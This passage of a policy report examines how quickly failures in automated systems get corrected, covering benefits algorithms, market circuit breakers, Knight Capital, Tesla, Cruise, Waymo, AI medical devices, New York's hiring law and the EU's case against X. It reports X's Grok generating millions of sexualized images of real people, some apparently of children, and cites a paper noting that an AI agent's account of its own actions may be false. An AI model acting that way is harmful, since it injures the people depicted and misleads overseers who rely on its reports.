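| SyRI | Nearly 2 years | No risk model | Everyone in the Netherlands |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | None after 3 years 4 months | Some customer information | Nobody yet |

People who consider courts too slow can point out that most of these systems had been running for years before anyone sued. The wait for a claimant can be roughly estimated. If each wrongly refused person has a small probability *s* of suing, and the program refuses *n* people a day, the average wait for a first lawsuit is

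1 ÷ (n × s) days

If a program wrongly refuses 50 claims a day and one in 10,000 of the people refused is willing and able to sue, the first lawsuit arrives after about 200 days. If secrecy makes people a tenth as likely to sue, the first lawsuit takes 2,000 days, or five and a half years. A three-year case brings the correction time to eight and a half years, during which the program refuses about 155,000 valid claims. Organizations that can sue without a victim, as in the SyRI case, could shorten the wait considerably.

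Litigation did, however, produce evidence that other checks had missed or failed to obtain. The Post Office had denied for years that Horizon was at fault, and Idaho had refused to release its formula. A judge can order a party to produce a document and punish a refusal. Australia's Ombudsman could also legally demand information, but Robodebt's officials misled him, and no opposing lawyers were there to challenge them. The courts' main advantage seems to be that an opponent presses for evidence and a judge can enforce the request. That matters more than technical expertise, which courts can get from witnesses.

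But courts have a mixed record. The Horizon civil case was necessary because criminal courts had already convicted about 1,000 people on the same software's evidence, and their power to order disclosure had not helped Misra. Famous lawsuits are also easier to study than the many that people dropped when the money ran out or never brought. Lord Beamish told Parliament in March 2026 that the Post Office had spent over £100 million of public money defending its position. The 555 claimants needed a commercial funder, who took a share of their settlement.

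Temporary orders like Idaho's may be the most promising way to make courts act faster. A judge who blocks a cut while the case continues stops most of the harm before the experts finish their analysis. Because she rules on less evidence, she will sometimes halt a sound program. That mistake does little harm only if the agency can still decide claims by hand.

Private software also changes while a case goes on. Workday bought HiredScore, an AI recruitment company, in 2024, a year after Mobley sued, and argued that HiredScore's features had nothing to do with his complaint. Lin also let applicants screened by HiredScore's tools join the case. A lawsuit can therefore extend to later versions of a company's software, but the plaintiffs will probably have to prove separately that each tool disadvantages older applicants.

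## Fast trading programs and automatic halts in financial markets

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt activity when it crosses a preset threshold. They need these rules because trading programs can crash a price before a person can react. Like a judge who temporarily blocks a benefits cut, a circuit breaker stops the harm before anyone has explained it, but it acts within seconds. Markets are the best place to check whether a stop can work when nobody has foreseen the failure.

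### The crash of May 6, 2010

The main account of the "flash crash" is a joint report by the staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stock markets. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) says that investors were already worried about Greek government debt before the crash, and that the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5% by 2:30 p.m.

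Much of the trouble started in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The report doesn't name the seller, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) says it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed.

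The company used a program that was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth, which raised the volume. If that doubled trading from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program would double its own sales from 4,500 to 9,000, even though no new buyers had arrived. The whole sale took about 20 minutes. When the company had made a sale of this size before, using a mixture of programs and people, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

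| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses the E-Mini |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many individual shares collapse, some to a penny |
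| 2:51 | The program finishes, selling into a rising market |
| About 3:00 | Most prices are back to sensible levels |

The Dow was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest, and about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared, according to CNNMoney. The main indexes closed down about 3%.

The five-second pause was triggered by software at the Chicago exchange where the E-Mini trades. The software is designed to detect cascades of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. CME Group, which owns the exchange, testified that just before the pause the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of only 1,100 contracts. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades (IFM, 2011). The price then rose by more than 40 points.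 Because a single event has no control group, buyers might have returned anyway at such a low price, but the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Individual shares kept falling, partly because of other pauses. Many trading firms had programmed their own systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data was wrong. These systems stopped at different times, and each stop left fewer buyers for everyone else. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares, including Procter & Gamble, but CME Group points out that these shares continued to fall as orders went to other exchanges, which may have had fewer buyers.

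In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech about the investigation, SEC adviser Gregg Berman compared this to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so nobody gets a good view. He recalled that Procter & Gamble was down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next because nobody would spend just $25 million on its stock at the first price.

That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. level. Few harmful decisions are so easy to undo. But the cutoff was harsh, because anyone whose stop-loss order sold Procter & Gamble shares at the bottom, 36% down, got nothing back.

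### Five months to explain five seconds

The regulators published a preliminary report after 12 days, but it explained little. The final report came on September 30, 147 days after the crash. According to Berman, the CFTC assembled the E-Mini data in a few weeks because the contract trades on a single market. The SEC needed three months to do the same for shares because every exchange kept records in its own format. More than 20 staff also interviewed traders, holding three or four interviews a day at the busiest point.

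Even then people disagreed about the cause. The fund had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts when the E-Mini hit bottom at about 2:45, which makes it look less responsible. Berman replies that the order mattered mainly because it changed other traders' behavior, and that this effect took a few minutes to spread. He found no support for the claim that high-frequency traders had directly caused the crash, or for the opposite claim that they had steadied the market. A CFTC commissioner concluded in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) that "there was no one culprit".

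Prosecutors later offered another explanation for the May 2010 flash crash. In April 2015, according to Encyclopedia.pub, the US Justice Department charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with 22 counts, including fraud and market manipulation. Just before the crash, he had placed orders to sell thousands of E-Mini contracts, which he planned to cancel, making it look as if far more contracts were for sale than really were. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but many economists doubt that his orders did much to cause the crash. The exchange's software could halt trading without identifying the cause, because it only had to detect that the price was about to fall too far.

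#### The audit trail

To get explanations faster, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail at the end of May 2010, within weeks of the crash. This single database would track every order in American shares and options from the moment a customer places it. Berman thought he could have given his speech a few months earlier if the database had already existed.

The database took more than a decade to build. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in November 2016. The exchanges missed their first reporting deadline a year later and replaced their contractor in 2019. Brokers began reporting in 2020. In February 2025, after disputes over privacy, the SEC told brokers they no longer had to report individual customers' names, addresses and birth years. That July, a federal appeals court threw out the arrangement for sharing the database's cost. At the start of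 2026, regulators had a working record of orders but had to ask brokers which individuals placed them.

The technical problem was difficult, but ten years is a long time for a regulator with legal authority and a clear example of why it needed the data. The exchanges and brokers had little reason to hurry because they had to pay for a system mainly for their regulator's use.

### How the halts work

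The United States introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after shares lost more than a fifth of their value in one day in October 1987. The halts did not take effect during the flash crash because the Dow never fell the required 10%. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading.

| Date | Reform |
|---|---|
| October 1988 | Market-wide halts begin |
| June 2010 | Trial of five-minute pauses for a large company's shares after a 10% move within five minutes |
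| November 2010 | SEC adopts the rule on brokers' controls |
| July and November 2011 | Brokers have to comply with that rule, in two stages |
| April 2013 | Price bands for individual shares begin, and market-wide thresholds become tighter |
| April 2019 | SEC makes the price bands permanent |

Under the present market-wide rule, trading in all American shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The first two thresholds do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

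The price bands, known as limit-up/limit-down, apply to each stock separately. For most large companies, they are set 5% above and below the stock's average price over the past five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody may trade the stock below $38 or above $42. If the cheapest offer to sell reaches $38 and buyers don't clear the offers at that price within 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, and all other exchanges must do the same. Under this rule, Procter & Gamble's share price could not have fallen 36% in a few minutes.

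The bands move with the average. If the average drops to $39, the bands become $37.05 and $40.95. A share that loses 1% a minute therefore stays about 2.5% below its recent average and never reaches the lower band, even though it loses 45% of its value in an hour. The rule stops sudden falls but not steady ones. That is probably right, because a steady fall gives people time to decide whether the news justifies it.

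A halt also doesn't remove a good reason to sell. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, and on one of those days, March 16, the index still closed 12% down.

### Knight Capital

Circuit breakers of this kind respond to prices, so they can fail to stop a firm's ruinous losses. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how this happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

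Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. The code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight's programmers had moved the part that counted completed trades and signaled Power Peg when to stop, and nobody had tested the function since. A technician forgot to copy the new code to the eighth server, and no colleague checked.

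When the market opened, that server switched on Power Peg. It received 212 small customer orders and kept sending out new orders to fill them because it got no signal that they were complete. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks and ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

Knight had a warning at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, when its systems began sending staff e-mails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled". The systems sent 97 of these e-mails, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior employees saw large positions building up in one account. They couldn't tell what was causing the problem, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system. They tried to repair it while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were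 working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Most of the 45 minutes was spent tracing the cause, while losses grew by about $10 million a minute. Disconnecting first would have made the total loss much smaller.

#### Checking orders before they reach the market

The SEC had already adopted its market access rule, which was meant to prevent this. The rule requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, and to reject any that would exceed a preset financial limit or that look like errors or duplicates. If a customer with a $10 million limit already has $9.8 million in positions and tries to buy another $500,000 of shares, the broker's software rejects the order. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

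The account in which Knight's unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so exceeding it didn't stop the orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate and all passed through that account, they would have exceeded the limit in less than a second.

Knight's compliance staff reviewed its controls in 2011 and decided that they satisfied the rule. They listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, but didn't ask what would happen if the order router failed. That October the firm lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk accidentally used test data, and it fixed only that problem. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, which was not what the rule required him to certify.

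Knight Capital paid a $12 million penalty in October 2013, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. A preset limit can trigger without human judgment, but someone has to test it beforehand.

### When a halt does harm

The price bands had their hardest test on August 24, 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after a slump in China. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day, in 471 shares and funds. Many of the 471 were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

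Normally, if a fund costs less than the shares inside it, traders buy the fund and sell the shares until the prices match. To do this, they need to know what the shares are worth. Suppose a fund holds shares in 100 companies, and trading in 20 of them hasn't opened or is paused. A trader has to guess what those 20 are worth, so she offers a low price for the fund to be safe or doesn't offer one at all. The fund's price then falls far below its real value, and trading in the fund is paused too. Some funds were paused several times in a row, and some pauses interrupted prices that were recovering.

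The rule worked as designed on each security, but it made other securities harder to price. Regulators and exchanges responded by changing how shares reopen after a pause, which took them until late 2017.

Another objection is that traders may rush to sell before a halt locks them in, which economists call the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. For example, an investor who must raise cash by this afternoon would prefer to sell gradually. But if the market is down 6% and a halt is due at 7%, she sells everything at once, and her sales help trigger the halt.

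On January 4, 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early that day. On January 7, it reached the 7% threshold within a couple of minutes of reopening from the first halt, and regulators suspended the rule that night. The rule seems to have contributed to the fall, but this episode can't establish how much, because Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons. Leaving only two percentage points between the thresholds was plainly a mistake, compared with six in the American system.

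More careful studies have found mixed effects. David Cho and colleagues found in 2003 that Taiwanese share prices rose faster as they approached the daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence that prices fell faster near the lower one. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath (2019) found that traders behaved differently in anticipation of the American single-share pauses, and that a pause helped the market find a price but left it more volatile afterward. A pause therefore probably doesn't calm traders, but it does give buyers time to arrive.

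### AI agents as traders

British supervisors began to ask in 2026 whether these rules would cope with AI agents. Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority, expects agents to help with trading and managing ready cash in wholesale markets. "Legislation will never keep up," he said in June in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026). His example was Buy Now Pay Later credit, which took about six years to come under the agency's formal authority, though he says the agency intervened before then. The News International's *AI outpaces regulation, Europe’s top bankers and regulators warn* quotes him as saying that some technologies now move "in weeks, or months".

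The Bank of England is more worried about agents that all do the same thing. It disagreed with Members of Parliament who had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach, and said in April that it was testing how agents might affect trading, including by "herding" (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, returned to the subject in *Agents of change* (2026). According to Computer Weekly, she thinks firms so far use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

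Herding would weaken the market access rule, because the rule limits each firm separately. Suppose 100 firms use agents built on the same model, and each agent may sell up to $50 million of futures. If the same news leads every agent to sell the maximum, together they sell $5 billion, more than the order that preceded the flash crash, and no firm exceeds its limit. Breeden's Bank is running simulations to find which features of an agent's design produce such behavior. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem) quotes her asking whether markets need new guardrails, "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", for when faulty models cause a meltdown. She thinks keeping a person involved in every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic.

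Some legal scholars draw a similar conclusion about regulation in general. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that current rules assume a firm's staff can foresee and control risks. But an agent chooses its own means to a goal, and its explanation of what it did may be false, so supervision after the event becomes ineffective. The paper also points out that a bank may not know about faults the model's developer has already found.

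That is a strong argument against relying on a supervisor's later review, but a weaker one against a preset limit. A broker's software can reject an order that is too large without knowing why an agent placed it, as it could have with Power Peg. Such limits seem less suited to an agent that does harm through many small trades, each normal in size and price.

### What other fields lack

Automatic halts work in markets partly because a price is public, changes within milliseconds and means the same thing to everyone. A regulator doesn't need to decide whether a 30% fall in two minutes is abnormal for a large company. Social media also produces plenty of data, but its algorithms increased time spent on the site, which looked like success while the harm was growing.

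The benefits program is a more hopeful case. Suppose caseworkers used to refuse 200 of the 1,000 claims they handled each day. Chance would normally move that figure by about 13 either way, so the 50 extra refusals caused by the payslip rule would stand out on the first day. A sudden rise in unemployment could have the same effect, so some alarms would be false. Almost any threshold would have caught the roughly fiftyfold jump in cases when Australia automated Robodebt. The agency had the figure but had not linked it to a halt, much as Knight had not linked one to its $2 million limit.

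A halt also has to cover every place the activity can move to. The E-Mini traded on one exchange, so one pause was enough. Shares traded on many exchanges, and when one slowed trading, sellers moved to the others until regulators imposed a common rule. An agency can switch off its own program, but a widely used AI model is run by thousands of organizations, with no equivalent of an exchange that could pause it for all of them.

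Finally, a pause in trading does little harm. Investors wait five minutes, and the exchanges can cancel the worst trades the same evening. If a benefits agency stops its program, families may go without money while caseworkers catch up, and a hospital can't suspend treatment for 15 minutes whenever its software produces odd results. The agency could adopt a narrower rule that halts only refusals and lets the program keep approving claims. It would then pay some people who weren't entitled to the money, and somebody would have to accept that cost before the program went into use.

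## Regulators and software-driven cars, medical devices, hiring tools and platforms

Few products outside finance stop automatically when something goes wrong. Somebody has to tell the regulator, whose staff then gather evidence and persuade or order the company to act. With cars and social media, this has taken from three weeks to almost six years. New York City's law on hiring software doesn't require anyone to stop using a tool that an audit finds biased.

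### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot steers a Tesla and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, doesn't approve such systems before they go on sale. If a vehicle has a safety defect, its maker must recall it. A recall to fix software may only involve an over-the-air update, so owners don't have to visit a dealer.

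NHTSA first investigated Autopilot in 2016, after a Tesla hit a truck in Florida and the Tesla's driver died. It closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. It opened another investigation on August 13, 2021, according to the trade blog Teslarati, after Teslas kept hitting emergency vehicles at the roadside. NHTSA later widened that investigation to examine whether Autopilot itself made drivers less attentive (NHTSA, 2024).

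That was hard to prove, because each crash seemed to be clearly the fault of a driver who wasn't looking. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains how investigators compared many crashes instead. In 109 cases where a Tesla had hit something in its path, they could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the danger before the crash. In 59 of those cases, it was at least five seconds, enough time for a car at 70 miles an hour to travel about 500 feet. In 82% of the 135 incidents where they could trace the driver's reaction, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot required too little attention from drivers for the amount of driving it took over.

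NHTSA began discussing its concerns with Tesla on October 16, 2023, according to its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), and Tesla recalled about 2 million cars on December 12. The recall came 28 months after NHTSA opened its investigation and almost six years after the earliest crashes in the agency's sample. In the year to August 2023, investigators counted 68 more crashes in which a Tesla hit something in its path, four of them fatal.

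A reporting rule probably kept the investigation from taking even longer. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Investigators had collected 446 possible Autopilot crashes from early 2018 to August 2022, about eight a month. Over the next year, they got 510 from the required reports, more than 42 a month. The rule can't explain the whole increase, because there were also more Teslas on the road by then.

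The update reached 98.8% of the recalled vehicles (2,007,492 of 2,031,220), according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that require a trip to the dealer rarely achieve that. But when NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it at once opened a "recall query" into whether the fix worked. It knew of 20 crashes in updated cars. Crashes of the same three types had averaged 18 a month in the year to August 2023, so 20 in about four and a half months might be an improvement. But the count was preliminary, and NHTSA was still asking how far the updated cars had driven.

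The regulator also had more specific doubts. When testers covered the camera inside the car, they could find no difference in the timing of warnings before and after the update. One new safeguard was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it on or off while driving. Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of another safeguard. A company that can fix 2 million cars over the air can also weaken the fix that way, so a regulator has to keep checking after the recall.

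Tesla also sends safety updates without a recall. In April 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into a feature that moves a parked car by remote control. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the incidents were mostly low-speed knocks with no injuries, and that Tesla had already sent updates to address them. That seems a sensible way to handle a minor fault. The case of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver assistance system, is more serious. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining nine crashes in fog and other poor visibility. The investigation began in 2024 and in March 2026 moved to the stage that can lead to a recall, which would cover 3.2 million cars. Tesla says its newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes.

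### Cruise and California's permits

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash the next day, as NHTSA's order required. The report left out the dragging, although NHTSA had received a video of what happened after the crash. A deadline can make a company report quickly, but someone still has to check the report against the evidence.

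California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says that when it met with Cruise on October 3, the company failed to disclose its car's attempt to pull over. The DMV obtained the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 22 days after the crash. It could act that fast because a driverless taxi company needs its permission to operate, and it doesn't have to prove a defect before suspending that permission. According to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the agency can suspend a permit immediately, and for as long as it likes, when there is an unreasonable risk to public safety.

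NHTSA took almost a year to impose its $1.5 million penalty on Cruise, which Fortune (2024) reported in September. The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the penalty did. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled all 950 of its cars, and never recovered its position. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

Suspending Cruise also caused fairly little disruption for everyone else, because the company owned every car and its passengers could take ordinary taxis. An order to switch off Autopilot would have taken a feature from some 2 million owners, many of whom would have sued.

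### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, corrected a fault much faster than Tesla, at least on paper. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on. The software had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses, and after an update this feature sometimes classified a car as blocking a stopped school bus and had it move. Most of the dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

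| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | First incident that Waymo later linked to the fault |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to send an urgent fix |
| November 5 to 17 | The fix reaches all 3,067 vehicles |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall |
| January 12, 2026 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

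According to Waymo, the fault lasted 56 days. Waymo issued the recall after the repair, so the paperwork didn't delay the repair. But the fault may have started earlier than Waymo says. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the city's schools had recorded six incidents since May, months before the update that Waymo blames. Either the cars had another fault or the same one began earlier.

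NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that the agency opened its investigation because of a news report rather than a report from Waymo. The agency's reporting order covers crashes, and nobody had been hit. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and, according to NHTSA (2026), filed the required written report on January 28. NHTSA had by then relaxed the deadline from one day to five. The order gets crashes reported quickly, but it didn't require Waymo to report a pattern of driving that could have led to one.

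The end date is also doubtful. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo had said it believed its software fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. But CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that Austin's schools knew of 20 violations by December 5, including one cited after Waymo had announced the repair.

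The incident in January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, reports that the car stopped and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No," and the car drove on. Waymo's update could not have prevented this mistake, because the software had sent the right query and the worker answered it wrongly. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the same bus.

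Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency: "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the fix. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Schools were closed for part of that time, but if the problem did end in March, the correction took about six months instead of eight weeks.

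California acted against Waymo in the same month over a different fault. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of freeway, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo then took its cars off freeways everywhere.

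Six days is very quick, but Waymo cars had already driven into construction zones in April and May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The company paused freeway rides, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, and later resumed the rides. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that on November 20 the company was still working on a fix for how its cars handle closed lanes. This time, the ban keeps the cars off California's freeways until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

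### Recalls of AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, but most AI devices reach the market by a route that rarely requires a new clinical trial. On this route, the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Health Forum*, checked the 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024 against the agency's recall records. They found that 60 devices, about 6%, had been recalled a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

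The 43% figure is a share of recalls, and the share of devices recalled in their first year was far smaller. As with the cancer retractions, the figure probably also makes recalls look earlier than they are, because the study ended too soon to include later recalls of devices authorized in 2024.

Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation tended to have more recalls, as one would expect if hospitals were finding faults that a trial would have found. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Pressure from investors may push companies to launch too early, according to the study. Alternatively, large companies may sell more units, so someone finds the faults sooner. An unvalidated device that hardly anyone uses could have the same faults and never be recalled.

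Device makers have a broader duty to report than carmakers do under NHTSA's order. They must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. They have only five working days if they need to act urgently to prevent serious harm. But a hospital has to recognize the failure first. If software misses a small tumor on a scan, the radiologist may miss it too, and when the cancer appears a year later, people may not think to check the software.

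#### Approving changes in advance

A software fix can itself need FDA approval if it significantly changes how a device works. Since December 2022, US law has let a maker get planned changes approved along with the original device:

1. The maker lists the changes it expects to make.
2. For each one, it describes the data it will use, how it will retrain and test the software, and what results count as a pass.
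3. It assesses the risks of the changes, separately and together.
4. The FDA reviews this plan with the application for the device.
5. The maker can then release any change that fits the plan and passes the tests, without applying again.

Suppose a program looks for strokes on brain scans. Under its plan, the maker may retrain it on scans from more hospitals and release the new version if it finds at least 95% of strokes and raises false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy patients. If the maker wants the program to look for tumors as well, it has to submit a new application, which can take months.

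These plans set a limit before anyone knows what will go wrong, much like the price bands on stock exchanges. But the maker runs the tests, so they depend on its honesty and on whether its test scans resemble those of real patients. The plans also do little about faults nobody anticipated. A maker can usually repair such a fault without a new application if the change only restores the device to what the FDA originally cleared, but that won't help if the original design was the problem.

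The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on some software that gives doctors a recommendation. Companies have no duty to report failures in software that isn't regulated as a device, so this change may reduce the number of known failures without improving safety.

### New York City's hiring law

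New York City's Local Law 144 was one of the first laws aimed at hiring algorithms. An employer that uses one to make or substantially assist its decisions must have an independent auditor test it every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city has enforced the law since July 5, 2023.

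Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody can tell how many of the employers without a visible audit broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool carries enough weight in the decision, and each employer judges that for itself. An employer that decides its tool doesn't count looks the same from outside as one that has no tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

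Publishing an audit can also be riskier than staying silent. If the summary shows that a tool selects black applicants at half the rate of white ones, black applicants can use it as evidence in a discrimination suit like *Mobley v. Workday*. The fine for staying silent can reach $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each day after, or about $546,500 over a year. But if an employer has a one in 1,000 chance of being caught, the expected fine is about $550, much less than an audit would cost.

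The real chance of detecting a violation seems to have been tiny. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that New York City's consumer and worker protection department had received two complaints about hiring software in two years. When auditors called the city's helpline to make such a complaint, operators misdirected 75% of the calls. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

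Better enforcement would produce more audits, but the city's law requires disclosure without saying what an employer must do about a bad result. An employer could publish terrible results every year and keep using the tool until somebody sued under another law. Employers and courts alone therefore determine how long such a tool stays in use.

### X and the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets the European Commission fine the largest online platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The Commission opened its first formal case under the act on December 18, 2023, against the social network X. It published preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X €120 million on December 5, 2025, almost two years after opening the case.

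The fine covered three offenses. X sold the blue check mark that had once meant it had verified an account, kept a poor public record of its advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted its public data. These offenses took hardly any time to notice, since anyone could see that X was selling check marks. Nearly all of the delay went into building a case that would survive a court challenge, which X has since brought. The Commission gave X 60 working days to say how it would correct the check marks, and 90 to submit a plan for the rest. The Commission had not yet decided the more important part of the case, on how X deals with illegal content and disinformation.

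Obstructing researchers is probably the most damaging of the three offenses, because outsiders need the data to find out what a platform's algorithms do. The two-year delay in correcting the obstruction also delayed the discovery of any other problems.

#### Grok's sexualized images

Weeks after the fine, in late December 2025, X made it easy to edit any posted photograph with Grok, its AI model. Users asked Grok to undress the people in the pictures, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or about 270,000 a day. By the same estimate, roughly 23,000 of the images appeared to show children.

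Officials acted within days. On January 2, 2026, India's government gave X 72 hours to respond. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, urgently contacted the company on January 5, and the European Commission ordered it on January 8 to preserve its documents. On January 9, X limited some image requests to paying customers. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia followed on January 11, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. On January 14, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. The Commission opened a formal case on January 26.

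The most important restrictions came about three weeks after the feature appeared, before any regulator had finished an investigation. Reuters journalists who tested Grok afterward still obtained sexualized pictures, even when they told it that the people pictured had not agreed. And nobody can take back the copies that users had already saved.

The Grok affair was easier to judge than the check marks. Victims could recognize themselves, many countries already banned such images, and X could restrict the feature without redesigning its whole service. The Digital Services Act would also have let the Commission act faster in the older case. The Commission can order temporary measures on preliminary evidence when users face serious and urgent harm. It nearly did so in April 2024 with TikTok Lite, an app that gave people vouchers for watching videos and that the Commission feared was addictive.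 TikTok suspended the rewards two days after the Commission threatened to do so.

### Why some corrections were faster

"To notice" runs from the start of the failure, or of the legal duty, until the relevant regulator had the essential facts.

| Case | To notice | To decide | To stop | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | More than 3 years | 28 months | Updates began within days; crashes continued | NHTSA questioned the fix in 2024; nearly all cars have it |
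| Cruise | 11 days | 11 days | Same day | General Motors ended its robotaxi funding |
| Waymo and school buses | 25 days | 13 days | 18 days, incompletely | NHTSA has been reviewing the fix since November 2026 |
| AI medical devices | Not measured separately | 43% of recalls within a year of authorization | Not measured | Makers can get planned changes approved in advance |
| New York hiring tools | Unknown | No decision | Left to employers and courts | State audit found weak enforcement in December 2025 |
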